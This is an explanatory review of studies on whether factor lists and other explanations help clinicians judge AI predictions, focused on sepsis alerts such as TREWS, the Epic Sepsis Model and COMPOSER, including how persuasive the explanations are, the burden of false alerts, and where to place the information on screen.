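The rise from 35% to 52% is the most encouraging result for factor lists, but it is weak evidence. The two wrong recommendations concerned different patients, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the second may have been easier to spot. The plot of earlier patients, which showed some of the tool's past mistakes, could have done more than the SHAP chart to make participants skeptical. The rise also amounts to only four people, and even if nobody did worse on the second patient, chance alone would produce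 a split that one-sided about one time in eight.

The SHAP chart could not show the cause of either error because the model did not include the chemotherapy complications. A sentence on the screen saying that CORONET ignores these complications would have addressed the problem directly. In the questionnaire, 57% of participants said the explanations had not changed their understanding of when and why the tool goes wrong, and 17% said they understood this less well than before.

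Wysocki and colleagues also timed the decisions. Participants who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without it. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with it and 61 without, although this difference could be due to chance. Explanations may therefore make people quicker to agree and slower to disagree. Practice could also account for the faster agreement, since participants always saw the patients with explanations last.

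Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, tested only correct predictions from health records. Twenty nurses, five doctors and three other health workers read a patient's past diagnoses and estimated the chance of a heart attack. They then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could revise their estimate. The explanation highlighted the diagnoses that had influenced the model, along with absent diagnoses that would have changed its prediction.

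The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. A nurse who first estimated 40% would typically stay there without an explanation and move to about 59% with one. That shift was an improvement because every patient in the study did have a heart attack, but it would be a mistake for a patient who did not. Participants' trust ratings barely differed between the two versions, and many disliked the explanation even though it had changed their estimates.

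In Bergomi and colleagues' Italian study of COVID-19 admissions, clinicians accepted most of the wrong predictions, but all of them saw explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience. One of the two clinicians who thought aloud spent longer looking at the data of the wrongly classified patients but accepted nearly all of the wrong predictions.

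### Advice on treating sepsis

Several larger or more realistic experiments concern treatment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues gave 24 intensive-care clinicians recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician, a model that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Each clinician treated four patients from real records, with no advice for the first, a written recommendation for the second, a recommendation with a SHAP chart of five factors for the third, and a recommendation with a chart of alternative treatments for the fourth.

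Clinicians rated the AI's usefulness 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, and its effect on confidence 1.1 points higher, with the SHAP chart than with the written recommendation alone. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with every version, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. With only 24 decisions per version, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

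Nobody knows the best treatment for these patients, so we also can't tell whether 42% agreement was too high or too low. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what most earlier clinicians had done. A newer experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), judges decisions by expert ratings and estimated mortality, which it describes as imperfect substitutes for whether the patient would have survived.

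The clinicians' comments are more informative than the percentages. Seven of the 24 ignored the advice throughout, while 12 followed parts of it, for example by accepting the fluid and postponing the vasopressor. One physician rejected a recommendation because the chart listed a low blood urea nitrogen, which did not seem like a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors. Developers hope for this kind of scrutiny, but the physician had misunderstood the chart. It showed only why the software had put the patient in one of its 750 groups, not why it recommended a particular treatment for that group.

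Eleven participants wanted information that the model lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how the patient's circulation responds to raising the legs. They recognized this gap from their own practice, without needing a list of factors.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied a larger sample of 86 intensive-care doctors. Each prescribed the same two kinds of drug, fluids and vasopressors, for 16 patients, sometimes with an AI-suggested dose and sometimes with the dose and a list of important features. Compared with the doses chosen by doctors who got no advice on the same patients, fluid doses shifted by 90 milliliters an hour with the AI dose alone and 85 with the list added. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the list.

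The list therefore did not make the advice more persuasive in this experiment. Perhaps the dose alone had already persuaded everyone open to persuasion. Several doctors commented that the listed variables seemed physiologically implausible, so at least some read the list critically. The study did not separate good advice from bad, so it can't show whether they criticized the right recommendations.

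### Safe and unsafe doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) did test physicians with bad advice. The 38 intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each saw six patients, four with safe AI recommendations and two with dangerous ones. For each patient, the physicians chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

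Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). They could clearly tell good advice from bad in this setting. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians had already examined the patient and committed to a dose of their own, so they could recognize the danger by comparing the recommended dose with their own.

Every recommendation came with four explanations, including a list of the five most important features, so the study can't show what the explanations added. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed usable data from eye-tracking glasses for 19 of the physicians. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They rested on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice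 was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample.

Festor and colleagues found no clear increase in physicians' attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe, but they say the comparison lacked statistical power. The data are compatible with a modest increase, so they don't establish that physicians fail to use explanations to investigate bad advice, although the result is often read that way. They also report that physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Relative to its size on the screen, the feature list attracted the least attention of the four explanations. Influential training examples attracted the most, even though physicians rated them the least useful.

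### Right and wrong advice on antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest comparison between explained and unexplained advice. In the study, 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated every drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with it, and a third of the recommendations were wrong.

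The explanations were a list of four features from the patient's history, a set of prescribing rules, or a "placebo" sentence that only named the type of data the model used. Without any advice, the average score was 0.357. With advice, the averages were:

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
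| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The feature list barely improved scores when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the list had the lowest score in the table and was the only combination significantly worse than no advice. This doesn't establish that the list caused the harm, because its score did not differ significantly from that of wrong advice with no explanation. But if the list were a strong safeguard, its score with wrong advice should have been above 0.298, and it was below that.

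Clinicians handled wrong advice best when it came with the prescribing rules, although this may also be chance. The rules included reasons for and against particular drugs, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, so a clinician could use them to judge the recommendation. The feature list gave only the reasons the model had supposedly used.

Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. The simulated model scored 0.667 on its own, while clinicians who had its advice averaged 0.356. An explanation that persuaded them to follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, would have raised their average.

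### The same reasons, more convincing

Khanna, Wang and colleagues found this kind of persuasion in *AI Transparency Paradox*. They had 257 Chinese medical students each work through 15 cases with five possible diagnoses. The students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned money for accuracy. The advice was right about 73% of the time, and randomly selected students also saw a sentence of clinical reasons for it. The table shows the average final probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis.

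| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Advice was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Reasons helped by 4.3 to 6.3 points when the advice was right and hurt by 4.4 to 4.9 points when it was wrong. These are ranges because the paper gives slightly different figures in different places. Overall, reasons helped by about 3 points because most of the advice was right.

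Wrong advice did the most harm to students who had started with the correct diagnosis. They had initially assigned that diagnosis a probability of about 80%, which fell to 36% after wrong advice without an explanation and 21% after wrong advice with one. The wrong advice therefore did about three times as much harm as the added explanation.

These results are worrying for sepsis alerts because most such alerts are false. If reasons add 6.3 points to accuracy when the advice is right and subtract 4.9 when it is wrong, they help on average only when at least 44% of the advice is right. With a PPV of 27%, as in the earlier example, they would reduce accuracy by about 2 points. The exact figures won't carry over from medical students to nurses, and missing sepsis is usually worse than treating a false alarm. Still, a display that makes every alert more convincing suits an accurate model much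 better than one with many false alarms.

### How far these results carry over

An experienced physician can tell when a recommended vasopressor dose is absurdly large, but an 18% risk of sepsis looks plausible even when it is wrong. The high rate at which physicians stopped unsafe doses therefore probably overstates how often they would catch wrong risk scores.

However, a risk alert is meant to prompt a clinician to examine the patient, and the examination may show that the alert is false whatever factors it lists. The Australian clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed intended to use alerts this way. Participants in the experiments with written cases could not examine a patient, so these experiments may overstate the harm from a persuasive explanation. The explanations also varied widely. Khanna and colleagues tested sentences that gave arguments for a diagnosis, whereas clinicians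 shown SHAP bars have to work out the argument themselves.

### Persuasion or a better check

The studies of heart-attack risk, antidepressants and diagnosis support the view that lists mainly persuade clinicians, as does the blood-ordering experiment, in which doctors moved further toward explained advice. Some evidence from outside health records also supports this view. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a biased model with image heatmaps as explanations reduced 457 clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing acute respiratory failure by 9.1 percentage points, and the heatmaps did not help them recognize the bias. But the two sepsis treatment studies are evidence against any general rule, because adding features to the advice did not noticeably change how often or how far clinicians followed it.

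The case for better displays starts with the kinds of error a factor list can reveal. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large study using medical images, written explanations led to severe over-reliance. But explanations were much more useful when correct advice came with a correct explanation and wrong advice with a wrong one. A factor list can pair a wrong alert with a wrong explanation when the alert depends on an impossible breathing rate, but not when it depends on four true facts about a bleeding patient. None of the experiments on health-record data above planted a mistyped or outdated value, so none tested lists on the kind of error that lists are best suited to reveal.

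Such a test would need a display that lets clinicians check the value against its source. For chest X-rays, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports that verifiable explanations encourage people to return to the image. The equivalent for a health record would be a lactate value shown with its time and a link to the laboratory report.

It would also help to know whether clinicians read a list's content or only notice that the list is there. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers randomly reassigned the contributions among the features and showed physicians the scrambled explanations without telling them. If physicians follow advice just as readily with a scrambled list, its content is not what convinces them.

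Showing uncertainty might help too. In the CORONET study, 22 of the 23 participants wanted to know how certain the model was, slightly more than wanted the factors. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single diagnosis and others a set of probabilities. When the advice was wrong and came with reasons, students who saw probabilities gave the correct diagnosis a higher probability (11.6%) than students who saw a single diagnosis (7.3%), although Khanna and colleagues stress that adding reasons did more harm to the students who saw probabilities. Those students also benefited less from correct advice.

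Training may also help, but general knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be enough. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and less accurate, yet they rated the recommendations as more useful. Training on the particular model, especially on what it leaves out, would probably help more. For example, a nurse who knows that a sepsis score makes little use of hemoglobin has a reason to check it when a patient triggers an alert just after surgery.

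## What happened when Johns Hopkins showed factors in its sepsis alerts?

By mid-2019, five Johns Hopkins hospitals were using a sepsis alert that starred the most important measurements behind each warning. Doctors and other prescribers recorded a response to 89% of the alerts, compared with 6% to 45% for most earlier systems. But staff using the system did not see the explanation of individual alerts as a main reason for using it. The hospitals never compared pages with and without stars, so nobody knows whether the stars helped anyone catch a wrong alert.

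### An icon on the patient list

Researchers at Johns Hopkins built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of hospital records. It uses vital signs, laboratory tests, notes, procedures, and past illnesses and medications. The developers left antibiotics out of the medication history, so an antibiotic order could not directly raise a patient's score.

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes the alert as an icon in the clinician's patient list, with no pop-up or pager message. Clinicians could carry on working without responding. Clicking the icon opened a page in the patient's chart with the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, the factors behind the alert, and the status of sepsis treatments. A nurse could look at the alert first and pass it on to a prescriber, who could then confirm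 that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information was available.

### What a star meant

The page listed the names and values of the measurements in the model. The software used the replacement method described earlier, substituting the population average, and starred the measurements whose replacement changed the predicted risk most (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). Staff did not see a ranking or any numbers for importance.

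Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 30%. If her lactate were average, the risk would be 18%, and if her breathing rate were average, it would be 25%. The changes are 12 and 5 points, but the page would give both measurements identical stars if they were among the top few. A nurse who doubts the lactate result would want to know the risk if lactate were normal. The software had calculated a number very close to that, but the page showed only a star.

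The software used only the size of the change in risk, so a star could presumably also mark a measurement that lowered the risk. For example, a low lactate would get a star if replacing it with the average raised the risk enough. Staff would have to work out from the value itself whether it had raised or lowered the risk.

The method can also overlook two measurements when either one alone raises the risk almost as much as both together. Suppose the risk is 5% for a patient with neither high lactate nor low blood pressure, 30% with either one, and 32% with both. For a patient with both, replacing either value with a normal average lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points. Both might go without a star, although together they account for 27 points. Shapley values would give each 13.5 points.

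### What 20 users relied on

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months and preferred it to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, a pop-up based on fixed rules. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test, even after the clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

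Most participants could not explain how TREWS differed from the old alert, except that it considered more measurements. Some wrongly assumed it also checked whether each measurement had crossed a fixed threshold. A nurse who believed this could easily misread a star as a sign that the value was abnormal.

Participants were not very concerned about these gaps. They did not think that understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decisions. One physician thought it would be enough to know that TREWS was "a machine learning tool and it does data mining." Lack of time also limited their use of the feature-importance information.

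This is quite different from the interviews described earlier, in which clinicians consistently asked to see the factors. The difference may be because most of those clinicians were judging imagined tools or mock-ups without time pressure. The stars may also have given TREWS users too little information to be worth checking, and a display showing the size and direction of each factor's effect might have attracted more use. The interviews can't show which explanation is right.

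TREWS users described other reasons for trusting the system. They had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, and some used it because a colleague or department head had recommended it. Others wanted to see validation studies, and one emergency physician would check the patients in a study to see "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating." Staff also valued being able to question the development team and have the alert adjusted for their unit.

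After hearing from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so there was usually something for a clinician to verify. Henry and colleagues think this probably increased trust. The requirement would not have prevented a false alert for the woman with the hip repair, whose creatinine was rising because she was bleeding. But a doctor who came to examine her kidney problem might well have found the bleeding, whichever measurements had stars.

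The disadvantage of waiting is that the warning comes later. When the interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms were apparent, some suggested evidence from clinical trials. Others said they might be persuaded if they dismissed an alert and later learned that the patient did have sepsis.

Research assistants familiar with the system interviewed 20 volunteers at one hospital. The volunteers' accounts are better evidence of what built their trust than of whether that trust was justified. Several worried about over-reliance, and one had seen colleagues follow a tool's directions and "stop assessing."

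### How prescribers answered 31,591 alerts

The adoption study, published as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022), recorded what prescribers did. Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits, counting each emergency visit or admission separately. The researchers later used the records to classify 9,805 of these visits (2.1%) as sepsis. TREWS had flagged 82% of the sepsis visits.

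The alert system flagged 31,591 visits in total. Prescribers evaluated 28,243 of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 10,644 (38%) of those. The following table combines these figures with the later classification.

| | Later classified as sepsis | Not classified as sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Prescriber dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
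| Total evaluated | 7,603 | 20,640 | 28,243 |

Prescribers confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and 25% of the alerts for patients without it, so they did not simply accept every alert. They accepted a much smaller share of wrong alerts than the Italian clinicians in the COVID-19 study, who accepted at least 72% of wrong predictions, but the Hopkins prescribers could examine their patients.

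The table may make prescribers look more accurate than they were, because the later classification required orders that indicated a suspected infection. If a prescriber wrongly dismissed an alert and ordered nothing, the patient might never meet the definition, and the dismissal would then count as correct.

The 5,256 confirmed alerts in the second column are not all mistakes either. Researchers disagree about how to identify sepsis from records, and some of these patients may have had it. Others may have had symptoms that justified treatment until test results came back. Henry and colleagues had no measure of unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, so they could not tell how often believing a false alert led to overtreatment.

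### True cases that prescribers dismissed

Henry and colleagues also examined which true sepsis cases prescribers dismissed. They included 2,463 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and whose prescriber responded within three hours. To be more certain that these were real cases, they required at least four days of antibiotics afterward, or antibiotics until the patient died or moved to a hospice or another hospital. Prescribers dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%.

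Prescribers were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient had at most one of three familiar signs: a lactate above 2, an abnormal white cell count or an abnormal temperature. Dismissals were also more common for younger patients, for patients with more severe acute illness, and on evening and night shifts. They were less common in the emergency department and among prescribers who had evaluated another TREWS alert in the previous 30 days.

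The result for familiar signs fits interviews in which clinicians say they trust a prediction more when it matches their own reasoning. This habit can help them dismiss false alerts. The woman with the hip repair had a lactate of 2.9, but her temperature of 37.9°C was not high enough to count. If her white cell count was normal, she would belong to the group whose alerts prescribers dismissed more readily, and dismissing hers would have been correct. If surgery had pushed the count above 12, she would have had two of the three signs, and the false alert would have looked more convincing.

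The same habit is dangerous for patients with unusual presentations of sepsis. A factor list might be most useful for these patients, because it could point out less familiar evidence. The study did not analyze which measurements had stars, so it can't show whether prescribers saw such evidence and rejected it or never looked at it.

Clinicians may have dismissed some alerts to save time rather than because of a judgment about the patient. Emergency departments get busier through the day and into the night, and Henry and colleagues suggest that dismissing an alert may have seemed quicker than evaluating it and completing the documentation.

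### Earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths

Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order sooner when a prescriber confirmed the alert within three hours. Their median time from alert to order was 1.85 hours shorter than for the other patients, after adjustment for differences in patients, prescribers and working conditions. This analysis covered 3,775 patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and got antibiotics within 24 hours after it.

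The comparison can't show how much of the difference TREWS caused. Suppose the alert has no effect. Doctors recognize sepsis on their own in 70 of 100 patients who have it and order antibiotics after one hour, but take three hours for the other 30. If they confirm the alerts for the first 70 and dismiss or ignore the rest, the patients with confirmed alerts still get antibiotics two hours sooner. Henry and colleagues could adjust for severity, symptoms and time of day, but the records don't show whether a doctor already suspected sepsis when the alert appeared. Excluding patients who already had antibiotic orders removes only the clearest of these cases.

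Adams and colleagues reported on deaths in a companion study in 2022. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that the study covered more than 764,000 patient visits at five hospitals, and that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in the hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. This comparison has the same weakness, because the adoption study found that prescribers dismissed alerts more often for severely ill patients, who are also more likely to die. Statistical adjustment can reduce that bias, but only to the extent that the records show how ill the patients were.

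Both studies were observational, meaning nobody randomly assigned patients, staff or hospitals to use the alerts. A later commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced sepsis mortality, but "trial" suggests stronger evidence than the study provides.

The researchers also have a financial interest in the system. Bayesian Health sells it, and Suchi Saria, a senior author of the adoption study, founded the company and owns part of it. Saria, Henry and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to income under a license agreement, and the university owns shares. These interests make an independent evaluation more important, though they are no reason to reject the data.

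Newer customer reports use the same kind of comparison. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*, James Leo of the Californian health system MemorialCare reports 90% adoption in its emergency department and mortality that is 3.6 percentage points lower when prescribers engage with the flag. Prescribers choose which flags to engage with, so the mortality difference doesn't show how many deaths the software prevented either.

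### Why the effect of the stars is unknown

Henry and colleagues suggest that showing the context of each alert, and so avoiding a "black box" presentation, may have improved adoption. They did not test this. All five hospitals used the starred page, so there was no comparison group without stars. An evaluation shows only that someone opened the page and recorded an answer, not that they read the list.

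Many other things about TREWS and its rollout could explain the 89% response rate. Users found it more reliable than the old alert, and it didn't interrupt their work. The developers trained staff, recruited clinicians to champion the system and sent weekly emails about how each unit was using it. The interviews suggest that several of these mattered more than the stars.

Even a higher response rate would not prove that the stars improved decisions, because stars might make false alerts as convincing as true ones. If the hospitals had shown stars to a random half of their prescribers, they could have compared which alerts each half confirmed and dismissed. A useful display would have raised the 71% or lowered the 25% without worsening the other figure.

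### The version that FDA cleared

On April 30, 2026, FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device (FDA, 2026), which CIDRAP identifies as the commercial form of TREWS. FDA had received the application almost 14 months earlier, according to its public database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Clearance means that FDA considers the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Unlike the ImmunoScore, the new device monitors patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

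The device uses 115 inputs and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High" in the EHR. Staff can open "a summary of clinical factors potentially contributing" to the flag, according to Bayesian Health's summary for FDA. The company does not explain there how the software selects these factors or whether it still uses stars. It describes tests of how measurement noise and missing inputs affect the device's performance and of whether users understand the device, but it reports no test of the factors themselves. Prenosis, by contrast, had to show how much the ImmunoScore's SHAP values changed with noise.

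The inputs include medications, procedures and orders for specialist consultations, so some factors could reflect what staff have already done or suspected. The Hopkins version left out antibiotics, but the public summary does not specify whether the cleared version does too.

Bayesian Health tested the device on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. Software first identified the visits that clearly did not involve sepsis, and physicians reviewed the rest. They found 233 visits with sepsis, about 3%. The device flagged 185 of these within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%).

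The company had set a target in advance that the lower end of that interval be above 80%, but even the estimate was below 80%. To meet the target with 233 cases, the device would have needed to flag roughly 198, or 85%. It easily met the corresponding target for patients without sepsis, leaving 89.5% of them unflagged. The FDA based its decision on the device's performance as a whole, including the accuracy of individual flags.

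A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The 79.4% therefore doesn't show how often the device alerted staff to sepsis they hadn't already recognized. CIDRAP reports that the device can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, but that figure describes only the earliest warnings. A test limited to flags before the first sign of treatment, like the one at the University of Michigan, would better show how often the device tells staff something new.

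### Why 11.7% and 38% are different measures

The test produced 1,895 flags, of which 221 were correct, so the PPV was 11.7%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 38% in the Hopkins study because they measure different things. The table also includes two intermediate measures calculated from the published counts.

| What counts as correct | Counted among | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A prescriber confirmed sepsis | Evaluated alerts, Hopkins | 10,644 of 28,243 (38%) |
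| Researchers later classified the visit as sepsis | Flagged visits, Hopkins | 8,033 of 31,591 (25%) |
| Reviewers found sepsis, with a flag within 24 hours of onset | Flagged visits, FDA test | 185 of 969 (19%) |
| Reviewers found sepsis within 24 hours of that flag | Individual flags, FDA test | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) |

The 38% is the share of evaluated alerts that prescribers confirmed. If they had confirmed all of them, it would have been 100%, but the software would have been no more accurate. Two of the other figures depend on reviewers who judged the visits afterward, and the Hopkins figure of 25% depends on a definition applied to the records.

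The 11.7% is also lower because it counts every flag separately. If the device flags a patient without sepsis four times, that adds four false flags but only one wrongly flagged visit. If it flags another patient three days before sepsis begins and again on the day itself, the first flag counts as false and the second as true. The 19% ignores repeated flags. It would be slightly lower if it included patients with sepsis whose only flags came at the wrong time.

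The software and the patients also differed between the two studies, so even comparing the 25% with the 19% doesn't show whether TREWS has become less accurate. The 11.7% is the most relevant of the four figures for a nurse who has to respond to each flag. At that rate, about seven in eight of the summaries of contributing factors that the nurse opens will explain a flag that is false or more than a day from the onset of sepsis.

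## Where should factors appear when staff are short of time?

The Bayesian Health device had a PPV of 11.7% in its test. At that rate, staff would open about 8.5 flags for each true one. If they spent 30 seconds on each list of factors, they would read for more than four minutes per true flag, before examining any patient. Hospitals have tried to limit this burden by choosing who sees the alert and where it appears. Their experience suggests that the person who decides whether to pass an alert on should see the full list, and that other staff need it only on request. This is a judgment based on how separate systems worked, because none of the hospitals below tested one placement against another.

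### Reading time for each true alert

The calculation is a single division:

$$\text{reading time per true alert} = \frac{\text{time per list}}{\text{PPV}}$$

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites PPVs from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments. The table covers that range and includes the 27% from the earlier hypothetical ward.

| PPV | Alerts per true alert | Reading time at 30 seconds per list |
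|---|---|---|
| 54% | 1.9 | 56 seconds |
| 27% | 3.7 | 1 minute 51 seconds |
| 11.7% | 8.5 | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| 5.8% | 17.2 | 8 minutes 37 seconds |

The reading time of 30 seconds is an assumption. Two clinicians in the Italian COVID-19 study averaged 17 seconds on a SHAP chart. At that speed and a PPV of 11.7%, staff would spend about 2 minutes 25 seconds reading for each true positive.

Repeated alerts add to the time staff spend reading lists of factors. The Bayesian Health test had about two flags per flagged visit. Reading the list at every flag would take 5.1 minutes per patient caught, compared with 2.6 minutes if staff read it only at the first flag of each visit. But a nurse who reads only the first list could miss a new result, such as lactate, that makes a later flag correct. A display could safely save most of the extra time by showing only what has changed since the previous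 flag.

### The Epic Sepsis Model's alerts

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a hospital risk score with too many alerts. At the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, it raised an alert in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. The model missed another 1,709 stays with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%.

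In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says Epic's model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older, simpler set of four checks on temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells. Even if that is true, nurses may still get more alerts than they can follow up.

The number of alerts can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, total alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported there were too many.

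Reading 1,363 lists at 30 seconds each would take about 28 minutes a day per hospital. If each alert also led to a five-minute check of the patient, the checks would take nearly five hours. Reading is therefore a small part of the work, and a list that prevented even a few unnecessary checks could be worth the time.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of the visits with sepsis, its positive predictive value (PPV) ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

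The new version also does much better before staff suspect sepsis. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when the test stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Kamran and colleagues had found the first version no better than chance in a similar test. Factors are most worth reading in an early alert, because staff haven't already worked them out. However, the test excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

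The alert burden depends heavily on how soon sepsis has to follow for an alert to count as correct.

| Sepsis must begin within | High scores per correct one | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24 to 69 | 12 to 35 minutes |
| 12 hours | 21 to 35 | 11 to 18 minutes |
| The rest of the stay | 4 to 8 | 2 to 4 minutes |

These figures count every score above the threshold, and the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays high all morning is counted many times. Staff wouldn't read the list every 15 minutes, so hospitals usually silence repeat alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low.

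Silencing alerts can also hide important ones. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of the sepsis model, without local adjustment, at three Boston-area hospitals. They found 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted by hospital stay, and 24 when they counted by individual prediction. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUROC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance.

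Early false alerts may suppress later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. For example, a false alert at 8 a.m. would silence the software until 4 p.m., even if the patient developed sepsis at noon. A hospital that silences alerts this way could still keep updating the score and its factors in the patient's record.

### A pop-up for the bedside nurse

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours. Emergency nurses at UC San Diego receive its alerts infrequently. An alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose risk is above the threshold, and it lists the model's top reasons. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are already in progress, or that they will notify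 the doctor immediately.

The two emergency departments had about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. At 30 seconds each, that is about 50 seconds of reading per nurse per month. Nurses left 5.9% of the alerts unanswered, and their pattern of answers stayed steady over the five months. This suggests that an interruptive alert with reasons need not cause fatigue when it is rare, though five months is a short time.

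After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without COMPOSER. The study had no comparison group from the same months, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. It also tested the whole program, including staff training and the new way of contacting doctors, so it can't show whether the reasons contributed.

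The nurses' answers suggest that the reasons did not help them filter out many false alerts. They chose to notify the doctor for about 55% of alerts. In earlier testing at the same sensitivity, 20.1% of the model's alerts were for patients with sepsis. If the rate was similar here, at least 35 of every 55 notifications were for patients without sepsis. Nurses may have been right to be cautious, since messaging a doctor takes little effort and a missed case can be fatal.

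COMPOSER also checks its inputs before it raises an alert. If a patient's data differ too much from the training data, perhaps because of a typing error, the software labels the case "indeterminate". This check catches some of the errors that a factor list is best suited to reveal, without taking any of the nurse's time. It would probably miss a plausible error, such as a breathing rate of 42 typed instead of 24.

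The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals also used few alerts, with less success. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) describe an alert that went to nurses through the EHR and to prescribers by text message. It showed recent laboratory results and 48 hours of vital-sign trends, but no ranking of factors. The developers set the threshold to produce about ten alerts a day across three hospitals. The PPV was 29%, but the model identified only 26% of the patients who developed severe sepsis or septic shock. Staff ordered slightly more lactate tests and fluids after the alerts began, but deaths did not change significantly.

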